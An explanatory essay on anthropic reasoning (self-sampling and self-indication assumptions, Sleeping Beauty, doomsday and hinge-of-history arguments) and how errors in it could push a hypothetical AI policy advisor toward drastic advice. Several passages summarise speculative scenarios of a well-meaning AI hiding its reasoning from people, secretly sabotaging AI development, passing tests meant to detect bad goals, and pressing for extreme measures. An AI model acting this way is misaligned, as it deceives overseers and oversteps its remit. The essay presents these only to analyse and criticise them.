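# Errors in anthropic and simulation reasoning as a cause of drastic AI decisions

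## Self-locating uncertainty and the rules proposed for handling it

Anthropic reasoning is a kind of probabilistic inference that takes into account that evidence exists only where there is someone to observe it. People who use it draw conclusions about the world from their own existence at a particular place and time. They have used it to estimate how long humanity will last, how common life is in the universe and whether we live in a computer simulation. The word has nothing to do with the AI company Anthropic. The cosmologist Brandon Carter coined the phrase "anthropic principle" in 1974. In *Anthropic Bias*, which gave the field much of its vocabulary, Bostrom (2002) reports that Carter regrets the name because the reasoning concerns observers in general, not human beings in particular.

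Bostrom introduces the basic problem with the example of a fishing net. Someone catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, with a net that lets anything smaller through, so the catch is no evidence that the pond lacks small fish. Existence filters observations in a similar way. Intelligent life evolved on every planet whose inhabitants wonder how easily it evolves, however rarely that happens elsewhere.

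Self-locating uncertainty matters in practice once governments and companies take advice from AI systems. Suppose a health ministry asks an AI advisor how much to spend on pandemic preparedness. The advisor shares the ministry's goals, and its figures on pathogens, vaccines and hospital beds are right. But it also reasons that if the number of humans and AI systems kept growing for centuries, those around today would be unusually early members of the whole population, so the growth probably stops soon. It therefore raises its estimate of extinction within a few years from a fraction of a percent to about 50%, and it recommends closing the borders now, although there is no outbreak anywhere. If the advisor has made a mistake, the mistake is in what it inferred from its own position in history.

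A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will an AGI ASI adopt the doomsday argument*, discusses cases like this one. An AI that wants to help and expects imminent extinction might search obsessively for hidden pathogens, impose preemptive lockdowns and campaign against technology. It might also hide its reasons, because people who leave AI systems out of the count would reject the calculation. These scenarios are speculative. The post's only numerical estimate, an added chance of catastrophe of about 0.1 percent, is the product of eight guessed probabilities, and it applies to an AI focused on its own survival, not a well-meaning one. Whether the inference can be trusted depends on rules that philosophers have disputed for decades, and those rules are easiest to see in cases that don't involve AI or extinction.

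### Knowing the facts without knowing one's place in them

*Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of Bostrom's book, begins with a dungeon of a hundred cells, each holding one prisoner. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. Every prisoner knows this but cannot see the outside of his own cell. A prisoner can therefore know every fact about the dungeon as a whole and still not know which prisoner he is. This is called self-locating uncertainty, which is uncertainty about who, where or when one is.

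Most of the people Bostrom consulted said that a prisoner should assign a 90 percent probability to being in a blue cell, and the case for that answer is strong. If the prisoners all used any other figure, an outsider could offer them bets that they were collectively sure to lose. The argument does not require that the prisoners were assigned to cells at random; they could have been there since birth. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) compares this to the Monty Hall game, in which a contestant gives each of three doors a probability of one-third without believing that the prize was placed at random.

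Self-locating uncertainty becomes hard to handle when the number of places a person might occupy depends on the fact in question. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga introduced in the journal *Analysis* in 2000. According to *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024), Arnold Zuboff had an earlier version, Robert Stalnaker supplied the name, and Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's paper on an absent-minded driver contains an essentially identical problem.

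On Sunday, researchers explain the procedure to Beauty, who then goes to sleep. They toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, she cannot tell which day it is. What probability should she then give to heads?

David Lewis answered one-half, and people who agree with him are called halfers. Beauty gave heads a probability of 1/2 before she fell asleep, and since she knew she would wake at least once, she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Heads-and-Monday therefore keeps a probability of 1/2, and the two tails awakenings get 1/4 each. If someone now tells her that it is Monday, she has to rule out Tuesday, and the probability of heads rises to (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. This is awkward because the researchers do not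 need to toss the coin until Monday night, so she could be giving 2/3 to heads on a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet.

Elga's answer was one-third. He reasoned that if Beauty learned the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday must be equally probable. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should give heads and tails equal odds, since the coin is fair, so heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday must also be equally probable. All three probabilities are therefore equal, and because they add up to one, each is one-third. Thirders, as supporters of this answer are called, also argue from frequency. In a thousand runs of the experiment, about 500 tosses land heads and 500 land tails, which gives about 1,500 awakenings, and about a third of them follow heads.

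Halfers accept that count but deny that it answers the question. Some writers conclude that there are two questions, one about tosses and one about awakenings, and that each camp has answered its own correctly. That may well be right, but Beauty still has to use some number if a decision depends on it, and the choice matters more as the number of awakenings grows. In Zuboff's version, one result of the toss leads to a waking every day for a long period. With a million wakings after tails and one after heads, a halfer still gives heads a probability of one-half, while a thirder gives it about one in a million.

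### Observers, observer-moments and reference classes

In this literature, an observer is any being that can have evidence and could wonder about its own position. Nobody has proposed a criterion for which beings qualify that others accept. Ćirković writes in *Is Many Likelier than Few* that the question of what counts as an observer plagues the entire field.

A reference class is the set of observers from which a person reasons as if he or she had been picked at random. Everyone in the dungeon belongs to the same reference class. The philosopher John Leslie argued that a class can also include people from different centuries. In his example, an experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand people in a much later one. Someone who holds an emerald but doesn't know which century it is should bet on the later one, because if every holder bets that way, five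 thousand win and three lose.

At the other end, rocks are outside the reference class. In the same chapter of his book, Bostrom shows why the boundary of the class matters even to someone who knows exactly where he is. A machine always creates a man in Room 1, and if a fair coin lands one way, it also creates something in Room 2. The man learns that he is in Room 1. On the reasoning Bostrom defends in that chapter, the man should give a probability of only 1/3 to the second thing's existence if it would have been another man, but 1/2 if it would have been a rock. His surroundings are the same in both cases, and the probabilities differ only because another man would belong in his reference class and a rock would not.

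The doubtful cases for membership in the reference class, between men and rocks, include gifted chimpanzees, people who have never heard of the argument, and superintelligent computers. The forum post's hypothetical AI faces this problem because it could count only AI systems, or AI systems and humans together, and the choice changes both how early it seems to be and whose end it should expect. Brewer and colleagues think the difficulty has been overrated. They argue that a reference class has no necessary link to consciousness, since one can ask what a particular rock shows about rocks in general, and that substantive conclusions stay the same whichever class one picks, provided it is large enough for the question. They offer intuitive arguments for this and leave the formal proof to later work, so for now the claim is promising but unproven.

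Some problems require a unit smaller than the whole person, because Beauty on Monday and Beauty on Tuesday are the same observer. *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of the book, therefore defines the observer-moment, a brief segment of an observer's life. In its example, a man with severe amnesia spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another. At any moment he should assign probability 2/3 to being in the first room, because two-thirds of his observer-moments occur there. The length of a moment makes no difference as long as all moments are equally long, but the meaning of "equally long" is less obvious for software. Bostrom suggests measuring by the amount of experience, in which case a mind running on a faster chip has more observer-moments per second than a similar mind on a slower one.

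### The two rules, worked on one coin toss

The self-sampling assumption, or SSA, is the rule that one should reason as if one were a random pick from all the observers in one's reference class who actually exist. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) splits it into two steps: give each possible world its ordinary probability, then treat yourself as a random pick from the observers inside that world. As a formula, for a hypothesis h about the world and a piece of evidence E about oneself:

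P(h | E) ∝ P(h) × n(h) / N(h)

Here P(h) is the ordinary probability of h, N(h) is the number of observers in the reference class if h is true, and n(h) is the number of those observers who would have evidence E. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one computes the right-hand side for every hypothesis and then scales the results to add up to one.

The self-indication assumption, or SIA, is the rule to give a possible world more weight in proportion to the number of observers it contains. Bostrom writes it as a correction to the starting probabilities:

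P′(h) ∝ P(h) × N(h)

If one puts the corrected probability into the SSA formula, N(h) cancels:

P(h | E) ∝ P(h) × N(h) × n(h) / N(h) = P(h) × n(h)

The total size of the reference class has dropped out, and only the number of observers with exactly one's own evidence remains. For that reason people who accept SIA need not settle who belongs to the class, so long as it includes everyone they might be. (Many later writers use "SIA" for the whole combination, where Bostrom used it for the correction alone.)

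Suppose a fair coin decides how many people will ever exist. Heads creates one person, and tails creates a hundred, one after another. Each person is numbered in order of creation and wakes up knowing all this except their own number. Under SSA, the probability of heads is still 1/2, since nothing has happened that favours either result. Under SIA, the weights are 1/2 × 1 for heads and 1/2 × 100 for tails, so the probability of heads is 1/101, a little under 1 percent.

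The person then reads the number, which is 1. This was certain if the coin landed heads, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred would read a 1. Under SSA, heads and tails each start at 1/2, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101, or about 99 percent. Under SIA, heads starts at 1/101 and tails at 100/101, so the same evidence raises the probability of heads to 1/2.

| | Heads, number unknown | Heads, after reading "1" |
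|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The chapter on thought experiments gives a short argument against combining the table's two one-half entries, which would put the probability of tails at one-half both before and after the person reads the number. Had the person read 57, tails would have become certain. Since some possible readings would raise the probability of tails, reading 1 must lower it, or the person's beliefs are inconsistent. Someone who begins at one-half must therefore move towards heads on reading 1, and someone who ends at one-half must have started out strongly expecting tails. Bostrom later avoided this conclusion by putting the person who has read the number into a different reference class from the person who has not. This restores one-half at both stages, but the answer then depends on the choice of class, when a rule of inference was supposed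 to settle it.

Widening the reference class can make SSA give almost the same probabilities as SIA. This happens if a million other people exist elsewhere whichever way the coin lands, and the class includes them. Under SSA, finding oneself among the people created by the coin toss is then evidence for tails, since it is a hundred times as likely after tails. The probability of heads falls to roughly 1/101 before the number is known and returns to roughly 1/2 afterwards.

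The ideas behind SSA and SIA predate their names. Carter originated the doomsday argument, which infers a shorter human future from our early place in the order of births, but never published on it. Leslie was the first to discuss it in print, and Richard Gott independently devised a version. In 1992 Dennis Dieks objected to it with something close to SIA, and in 1994 Kopf, Krtous and colleagues showed that the SIA effect exactly cancels the doomsday argument's, as in the table's right-hand column. Bostrom turned the argument's premise into SSA and named SIA in order to reject it. The dispute is still open. Neal (2006) observes in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that Sleeping Beauty arguably supports SIA while another well-known thought experiment makes SIA look absurd, and proposes a third rule. Carlsmith (2022) argues in an Oxford thesis,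 *A Stranger Priority*, that SIA is better than SSA.

### From evidence to act

A probability does harm only when someone acts on it. An agent starts with ordinary evidence, makes an anthropic adjustment, arrives at a probability, weighs the stakes, and then acts. The coin-toss world is simple enough to show all five steps.

Suppose that person number 1 is in a freezing room with a store of food, and a fair coin has determined whether ninety-nine others are on their way. He will die unless he burns the food for warmth, but if he burns it and the others are coming, they will starve. Once he takes into account that he is number 1, the probability that they are coming is 1/101 under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and 1/2 under the self-indication assumption (SIA). Burning the food would therefore kill 0.98 people in expectation under SSA and 49.5 under SIA. If he counts every life equally,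 he burns the food under SSA and freezes under SIA, even though his facts and values are the same in both cases.

The margin under SSA is thin because the expected loss stays just below one life however many people tails would create. SSA lowers the probability of tails roughly in proportion to that number. Under SIA, the expected loss keeps growing with the number of people. The rules therefore differ both in the probabilities they give and in whether enormous stakes can dominate a decision. The decision theories that turn those probabilities into acts are also disputed.

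In the case of the ministry and its advisor, the adjustment is the step most likely to go unnoticed. Epidemiologists can check the ordinary evidence and ministers can argue about the stakes, but if a claim about reference classes multiplies the estimated risk by fifty or a thousand, the final advice may show only the high estimate.

Such a chain can end badly in two ways. The advisor may become reckless, recommending measures that no ordinary evidence would justify because it takes extinction to be close or the number of observers at stake to be vast. Or it may become paralyzed and give up on the future, as when the forum post's well-meaning AI treats investment in AI development as wasted money because it expects AI to decline soon. The same belief can lead to either outcome. The post considers an AI that gives SSA a weight of 20 percent and so keeps a 20 percent probability of near-term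 extinction that no protective act reduces. The post predicts that the AI will respond with ever more extreme protection, but it could as reasonably stop trying.

Carlsmith describes how SSA, SIA and simulation arguments all cast doubt on a view behind many long-term plans, that people today live very early in a civilisation that will one day fill the reachable universe. He also warns against dismissing such arguments merely because they are strange, since refusing to consider strange truths can make attempts to do good ineffective and perhaps harmful.

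## Doomsday arguments and the plans they would recommend

If humanity has a long future, people alive today are among the earliest humans who will ever live. The doomsday argument treats our place in the order of births as evidence against such a future. It needs only the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a rough count of past births and Bayes' rule.

### The birth-rank argument in numbers

Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, works through the argument with two hypotheses. On the first, 100 billion humans will ever live, so humanity dies out fairly soon. On the second, the total is 100 trillion. He takes a person alive today to be about the 60 billionth human. Other counts of past births are higher, but any birth rank that both hypotheses allow gives the same result. Under SSA, the chance of having exactly that rank is 1 in 100 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 100 trillion on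 the second, so our rank is 1,000 times less likely on the second hypothesis.

Suppose that ordinary evidence about wars, pathogens and technology has made someone 95 percent confident in the long future, which means odds of 19 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods:

19 × 0.001 = 0.019

Odds of 0.019 to 1 give the long future a probability of about 2 percent and extinction at the smaller total about 98 percent. The person reaches these probabilities without learning anything about any particular danger.

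The starting figure of 5 percent is within the range of forecasters' estimates. According to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the mean forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus in March 2026 was a 5 percent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for the same period is one in six, which the argument would raise to 99.5 percent. These estimates run to 2100, while 40 billion more births would take about three centuries at the present rate, but the size of the increase is the same.

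An advisor who believed the adjusted figure would also use it to judge safety measures, with an odd effect. The table applies Mogensen's ratio to several starting risks.

| Extinction risk on ordinary evidence | Risk after the birth-rank adjustment |
|---|---|
| 5% | 98.1% |
| 1% | 91.0% |
| 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.01% | 9.1% |

A programme of vaccines and arms control that cut the ordinary risk from 5 percent to 1 percent would be a historic success. After the adjustment, it seems to lower the risk by only seven percentage points, while the next cut, from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, seems to lower it by 41. An advisor that values measures this way will find sensible ones almost useless and will either keep looking for something extreme or conclude that nothing available is enough. Whether it should value them this way is a question for decision theory, since no measure changes anyone's birth rank.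 The adjustment also raises the probability of every cause of extinction in the same proportion, because a birth rank of 60 billion is just as likely whether a virus or a war ends the sequence. It therefore gives the advisor no more reason than before to look for a virus rather than a war.

### Replies to the birth-rank argument

Many philosophers respond with the self-indication assumption (SIA), which gives a possible world more weight the more observers it contains. Here it multiplies the odds of the long future by 1,000, from 19 to 1 up to 19,000 to 1. Taking birth rank into account then brings the odds back to 19 to 1, so the risk is 5 percent again. Mogensen points out that this works for any reference class, as long as both steps use the same one. But applied to cosmology, SIA would let a philosopher announce the outcome of a physics experiment before anyone ran it, and many people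 find that worse than the doomsday argument.

Dieks (2007) gets the same cancellation without invoking SIA. He argues that if we forgot the date, our degrees of belief about the future should change drastically, and that learning the date again should exactly undo the change. He concludes that people who answer one-third in the Sleeping Beauty problem should find the doomsday argument ineffective, while people who answer one-half should agree that doom is imminent. He thinks the second group is wrong. If he is right about the connection, an advisor's answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem commits it to a view about human extinction, and people asking it about pandemic spending would not think to check that answer.

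Another objection concerns the reference class. The factor of 1,000 is the ratio of the sizes of the class under the two hypotheses. If the class contains only people born before 2100, its size is nearly the same under both, and the 5 percent probability stays at about 5 percent. If the class contains all humans, the probability rises to 98 percent. Bostrom rejects the argument because there is often no principled way to choose between classes, and he trusts reasoning from SSA only when its conclusion survives a change of class. Mogensen replies that every inference from a frequency requires sorting cases into classes, so if this objection were fatal, it would also be fatal to a great deal of ordinary induction. That is true, but in ordinary induction the reasonable classes usually give similar answers, and here they give answers as different as 5 and 98 percent.

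Brewer and colleagues draw a milder lesson, that knowing one's birth rank only rules out totals smaller than that rank. Being the 60 billionth human rules out a total of 50 billion, but it doesn't change the relative odds of 100 billion and 100 trillion. On their account, a person can run the analysis for *Homo sapiens* and again for the whole genus *Homo*, where their birth rank is larger, and the two results don't conflict.

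Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, answers the doomsday argument with a version of David Lewis's Principal Principle, a general principle about chance that isn't specific to observers. Under Lewis's principle, someone who knows the objective chance of an event should normally give the event that probability. For example, someone who knows a coin is fair should give heads a probability of one-half, unless they have seen how it landed. Thomas's version applies whenever a person's evidence picks out exactly one individual and one time in each world that is still possible.

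In Thomas's example, humanity has a known one-half chance of ending after 100 billion people and a one-half chance of ending after 100 quadrillion. A person then learns that he is the 70 billionth. According to the doomsday argument, this raises the odds of early extinction by a factor of a million. But exactly one person is the 70 billionth human in either world, so Thomas's condition holds, and the person's probability for early extinction must equal the known chance of one-half.

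So before learning his rank, the person should have put the odds at a million to one in favour of the long future. Thomas accepts this, though he calls it "ridiculously" confident. Such a person would have had essentially no information about who or when he was, and Thomas doesn't think we should worry much about surprising results for minds in such an exotic state. Real people are never in that state. Someone who knows that the extinction lies in the future has already ruled out being one of the people who come after it.

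The same principle gives one-third for Sleeping Beauty, even though Lewis himself answered one-half. He could defend that answer only by claiming that once Beauty hears it is Monday, she has evidence that means she should no longer rely on the chances. Thomas finds that claim hard to justify independently.

His reply covers only cases with known objective chances, and nobody knows the chance of extinction the way we know the chance of a coin landing heads. Still, it needs neither SIA nor a reference class, and it implies that the estimate should stay where the evidence about pathogens and weapons puts it. An advisor can reach 98 percent only by rejecting SIA, rejecting Thomas's use of chances, and insisting that the reference class is all humans who will ever live. The next version of the argument drops the restriction to humans.

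### Counting AI systems as observers

There is a quicker form of the doomsday argument that asks for no starting odds. Let n be the number of observers so far and N the number who will ever exist. Under SSA, one's position n/N is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The total exceeds k times the number so far only if n/N is smaller than 1/k, so:

P(N > kn) = P(n/N < 1/k) = 1/k

With k = 20, there is a 5 percent chance that the total will be more than 20 times the number so far. With k = 2, there is an even chance that the number so far will never double.

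This is not very alarming for humans, and no government would close its borders over it. Another 60 billion births would take about 460 years at today's rate of roughly 130 million a year, so the even chance of humanity ending is spread over that whole period.

However, the number of AI systems may double in months. If the total number of AI systems so far doubles every T years, then after m doublings it is 2^m times as large, and the chance of getting that far is 1/2^m. The chance that the sequence continues for another t years is therefore 2^(−t/T). The table gives this chance for three doubling times chosen for illustration.

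| Doubling time | End within 1 year | End within 5 years | 95% chance of an end within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 75% | 99.9% | 2.2 years |
| 1 year | 50% | 97% | 4.3 years |
| 2 years | 29% | 82% | 8.6 years |

With a six-month doubling time, the same rule that allowed humanity 460 years for its even chance allows AI systems six months.

An advisor may instead count humans and AI systems together. Suppose there have been 60 billion humans and one billion AI systems, and that the AI count doubles every six months while human births are too few to matter. The combined total then takes about three years to double. Once there are 60 billion of each, doubling takes nine and a half months, and when AI systems outnumber humans a hundred to one, it takes almost exactly six months. So the advisor's estimate of the danger to humanity rises as companies deploy more AI systems, even if every pathogen,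 weapon and treaty stays the same. The hypothetical health ministry's 50 percent comes from this calculation.

The formula implicitly assumes a prior. Bayes' rule gives exactly 1/k if one starts by giving each total N a probability proportional to 1/N, which treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, and then multiplies by the factor 1/N that SSA assigns to one's own rank. An advisor that knows about chip factories under construction has better information than that and should use it, but this would not help much if the advisor kept SSA. Ten more doublings multiply the count by about 1,000, so a 95 percent forecast of ten more doublings would fall to 2 percent, just as Mogensen's long future did.

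There is a more practical reason to distrust the 50 percent. Suppose the number of AI systems doubles twenty times and then stops for good, and at the start of each doubling an advisor warns of an even chance that the count will never double again. Half of all the AI systems that ever exist belong to the last doubling, so if every system predicted that the end was less than one doubling away, half would be right. SSA is accurate in this sense, as a proportion of observers. But a government acts at particular dates. It would hear the warning twenty times, and the count would double after each one. If it imposed emergency measures each time, it would bear the burden of them twenty times before the end came.

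Even a correct doomsday prediction might involve no disaster, because the calculation is only about the end of a sequence of observers. If an advisor counts only AI systems as observers, the sequence could end because people lost interest in building them, or because one long-lived system replaced millions of short-lived ones. Humans could do very well in either case.

The forum post about AI and the doomsday argument is largely a list of ways an AI might act on such a prediction anyway. In some scenarios, a well-meaning AI counts both humans and machines as observers. Besides the lockdowns and the search for hidden pathogens, this AI might build giant arrays of telescopes to watch for threats from space, baselessly suspect other AI systems or even itself of being misaligned, and press for a permanent end to AI development. It might secretly sabotage that development, and it might hide its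 forecast partly to comfort people in what it believed were their last days. Because its goals would be kind, it could pass many tests meant to detect bad ones. A self-interested AI with the same belief might see other AI systems, and humans too, as rivals using up a limited stock of observers.

All of this is speculation, and the post reports no test in which an AI system reasoned or behaved this way. The concealment scenario is the most worrying because it would remove the best safeguard, a person reading the argument and objecting to it. The idea of a limited stock of observers is also a mistake on the argument's own terms. SSA gives a probability distribution over how many observers there will be, not a quota, so preventing the creation of a machine gains humanity no extra years unless evidence about the total somehow gives control over it.

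### An argument for complacency

The same style of reasoning can make an advisor relax. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) starts from a difficulty for SSA. If a person should expect to be a typical conscious being, it is strange to be human, because other animals vastly outnumber us. Pereira therefore weights each moment of experience by the size of the mind that has it. Under this "super-strong" self-sampling assumption, a human moment counts for far more than a mouse's, so being human may be typical.

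Pereira then applies the weighting to the future. He uses the philosopher David Chalmers's term AI++ for a system that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. If anyone creates one such system, he argues, many will follow, and if they are conscious, they will have most of the conscious experience there ever is. Being human would then be very untypical, so such systems probably won't have most of the experience, and probably nobody will create one. If superintelligent minds would reduce the human share of all experience a thousandfold, someone who began by thinking them 50 percent likely would end at 0.1 percent. Pereira adds that the argument also lowers the probability of human-level AI, though perhaps not below one-half.

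An advisor that accepted this argument would tell a government that controlling superintelligent systems was a poor use of money. That would be a serious error even if the argument were sound, because whatever stops us from building superintelligence could itself be a catastrophe. Pereira concedes that he has only argued that there may be an obstacle, without identifying one, and his list of possible obstacles includes humanity destroying itself.

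The reasoning also has gaps. Pereira's reference class is every conscious being in the universe, and he says that his conclusion concerns intelligent species as a whole. If one planet produced superintelligence and millions did not, the average would barely change. The broad class makes the argument principled, but it also leaves only weak evidence about Earth. SIA removes the effect altogether, since the number of people in our position today is the same whether or not superintelligent machines come after us.

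Pereira infers from the fact that he is human that advanced AI will be rare. An AI advisor that counts itself as an observer can't start from that fact. If it applies SSA to its own early place among AI systems, it reaches the forum post's prediction of an imminent end, but if it starts from a human's position instead, it reaches Pereira's reassuring conclusion. Its advice on whether to fear AI would then depend on whose position it reasoned from.

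### The argument from our importance

Mogensen doesn't accept the birth-rank argument, but he offers a successor, Doomsday Redux, which starts from how important we seem to be. Many writers believe that we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the time of perils, when a species on Earth can for the first time destroy itself, and can also make itself much safer by spreading to other planets. If it survives the next few centuries, it may last for an immense time at low risk. People alive now can raise or lower its chances, for example by campaigning for nuclear disarmament, and nobody later will face a decision as important.

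Mogensen defines a person's importance by how much they could change the total value of human history, for better or worse. He scores each act open to the person by the size of the changes it might cause, weighted by their probability, and the highest score is the person's importance. Someone who could have reduced the risk of extinction but didn't is therefore still important.

Suppose that 10 billion people live during the time of perils and that they are the most important people who will ever live. They are 10 percent of everyone if 100 billion humans ever live, and 0.01 percent if 100 trillion do. Under SSA, we are therefore 1,000 times less likely to be among them if the future is long, so a 5 percent probability of a short future again becomes 98 percent.

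Mogensen argues that SIA can't block the doomsday argument a second time. If someone knows only "I am here now", those words pick out a spot that exactly one person occupies, whether the future is short or long. A person picked at random from all humans is 1,000 times more likely to be the one in that spot if the total is 100 billion than if it is 100 trillion. This knowledge therefore favours the short future by 1,000 to 1, which exactly cancels SIA's preference for the long one.

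Learning one's birth rank afterwards adds nothing. If someone would occupy a position even if humanity died out early, that position must come before everyone who would exist only if humanity survived longer, so "I am here now" already contains everything relevant in the birth rank. Mogensen rejects the original doomsday argument for this reason. He says importance is different because nobody can deduce it from "I am here now". In his view, it is new evidence against a long future, and using SIA to offset it as well would count SIA twice.

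Mogensen's simplified numbers seem to undermine this step, because all 10 billion important people are among the first 100 billion. Someone who already knows, from "I am here now", that they are among the first 100 billion has a 10 percent chance of being important whether humanity ends there or another 99.9 trillion people follow. Learning that they are important is therefore no evidence for either outcome. Mogensen is right that one can't deduce importance from "I am here now", but evidence can be uninformative without being deducible from what one already knows. So anyone who accepts SIA appears to have an answer to both arguments, while the argument from importance remains a problem for people who hold SSA on its own.

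Mogensen considers two ways such a person might avoid the conclusion, both of which have problems. The first is to suppose that the danger never passes, which would make our situation typical. But at a risk of 15 percent per century, extinction is more likely than not within 450 years and more than 99 percent likely within 3,000, so this is little better than the conclusion it avoids. The second is to suppose that danger returns in the very distant future, when the stars burn out. Our level of risk would then be ordinary, but our importance would still be unusual, because far fewer future lives would be at stake at that time than now.

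Mogensen sees one real way out, which is to doubt that we can affect the outcome. Perhaps anything we do "washes out" in complicated institutions and networks, leaving us helpless to prevent a catastrophe. We would then live through the time of perils with no more influence than people in other centuries, and our position would not be surprising under SSA. Mogensen says he doesn't know which conclusion to draw but leans towards this one, and he is unsure whether reducing extinction risk would still deserve priority for someone who drew it.

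### Whether we live at the hinge of history

The belief that this century matters more than any other has its own literature. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the belief its name when he wrote that we live during the hinge of history. MacAskill doubts it in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), and his doubts lead to different advice from Mogensen's.

MacAskill calls a time influential if a unit of resources spent directly at that time can do a great deal of expected good. He examines the claim that we are among the most influential people ever. If just a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way each came to hold as many people as Earth does, a trillion trillion people would still be to come. Under SSA, the starting probability of being among the million most influential of them is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in a hundred million.

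A low starting probability is not by itself a reason to doubt a claim. Any particular order of a shuffled deck is extremely improbable, yet we believe it when we see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them, because that would make the order likely. MacAskill thinks that our apparent importance is "fishy" in the same way, since faulty reasoning could easily make people think that they live at the turning point of history. We notice what happens around us more than what will happen later, and people who want action on extinction risk have a motive to find the case for it convincing.

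Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about 10 million. A well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance supplies a factor of about 3. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology are millions of times stronger. He grants that our small population, our confinement to one planet and our very fast economic growth are real evidence of unusual influence, but he takes them to point to the next few thousand years rather than to us in particular.

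He also argues from past trends. An educated European of 1600 believed in werewolves and saw little wrong with slavery. That person would have done more good by leaving money to us than by trying to improve the distant future directly. Knowledge and moral understanding have kept growing, so our successors will probably spend resources better than we do. He concludes that impartial altruists should generally invest, and he counts recruiting more altruists as investing. At a real return of 5 percent a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

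MacAskill accepts SIA and agrees that it neutralises the doomsday argument, but he cites Mogensen's paper for the view that the question of our importance remains. Both find our apparent importance surprising. Mogensen asks what the world would have to be like for it to be unsurprising, while MacAskill suspects that we have misjudged how important we are.

In an online discussion, Greg Lewis replied to MacAskill that we only need to compare ourselves with people to whom we could pass resources, perhaps those of the next thousand years. MacAskill answered that we are still unlikely to be the best placed of all those people. Ord proposed a different starting distribution that makes early people more likely to be influential. MacAskill objected that the results depend heavily on the reference class, and that Ord's rule would have predicted that the most influential people were already dead.

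The most detailed reply is from Mogensen (2022), who argues in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill is discussing a different claim from Parfit's. For Parfit, the hinge is a time when humanity's survival is in doubt. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity goes on to settle the stars, so if we knew his version to be true, preventing extinction would not be urgent.

One could repair the definition by requiring only that the expected number of future people be astronomical, but then the starting probability would no longer be tiny. If N is the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions, the chance of being among the top million is the average of 1/N over all the possibilities, not 1 divided by the average of N. The two can differ greatly, because a few short futures dominate the first and a few enormous ones dominate the second. If there is a 10 percent chance that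 today's 7.7 billion people are the last, that possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is about thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

Mogensen's correction is right as a matter of probability, and it leads back to his earlier argument. Our importance stops being wildly improbable only because there is a real chance that few people will come after us. Under SSA, anyone who defends the claim that we live at the hinge of history in this way, and then takes our importance as established, has to give more credence to a short future.

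Mogensen also finds the argument from past trends unclear. MacAskill doesn't say exactly what separates spending from investing. Teaching people to oppose torture seems to count as spending, while recruiting altruists counts as investing. More seriously, a rising trend in the good that direct spending achieves doesn't show that we should wait, because the good that investment achieves may have risen just as fast. This considerably weakens the case for saving, but it doesn't affect MacAskill's warning about bias, which is the most useful part of his paper for anyone who designs an AI advisor. A system that concludes that humanity's survival depends on its next recommendation should first look for a mistake in its reasoning. Somebody may one day be in that position, so the system must also be able to accept the conclusion when the evidence for it is sound.

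### Expecting doom or expecting powerlessness

Someone who relies on SSA alone, and who trusts the evidence that our century looks decisive, has to give up a long future, our influence over it, or some of each. A small extension of Mogensen's example shows how sharp the choice is. Begin with 95 percent confidence in a long future and, independently, 99 percent confidence that people alive now can influence whether it happens. If they can, then as before they are 10 percent of all people in a short history and 0.01 percent in a long one. If they can't, assume for simplicity that everyone who ever lives is equally powerless, so that there is nothing unusual about us. SSA then gives these results:

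| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Share of people as important as we are | Probability after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short future, we have influence | 4.95% | 10% | 32.9% |
| Long future, we have influence | 94.05% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| Short future, we have no influence | 0.05% | 100% | 3.3% |
| Long future, we have no influence | 0.95% | 100% | 63.1% |

The second row, which describes what most people who plan for the distant future believe, falls from 94 percent to less than 1 percent. Most of the probability goes to powerlessness, which started at only 1 percent, and this gives some support to the view Mogensen leans toward. Much of the rest goes to extinction.

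The advice depends as much on how an advisor uses this table as on the numbers in it. If the advisor plans for the most probable case, it will tell the ministry that nothing the ministry does affects the long run, and that money for preventing extinction would be better spent on hospitals. If it multiplies probabilities by stakes, it will set aside the two cases in which people are powerless, except for the costs, because acts there make no difference to survival. In the remaining cases, where people do have influence, the probability of extinction is 98 percent. The advisor can therefore recommend closing the borders tonight even if it believes that humanity is probably safe and probably powerless.

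## Discounting a record of survival

People who estimate the risk from asteroids or supervolcanoes usually count how often such disasters happened in the past, rather than reasoning from birth ranks. That record looks reassuring, since life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years and *Homo sapiens* at least 200,000. Some writers argue that it should reassure us much less, because nobody would be here to read it if a disaster had wiped out humanity or its ancestors. An AI advisor that accepted this argument would disregard some or all of the record and raise its estimates of danger.

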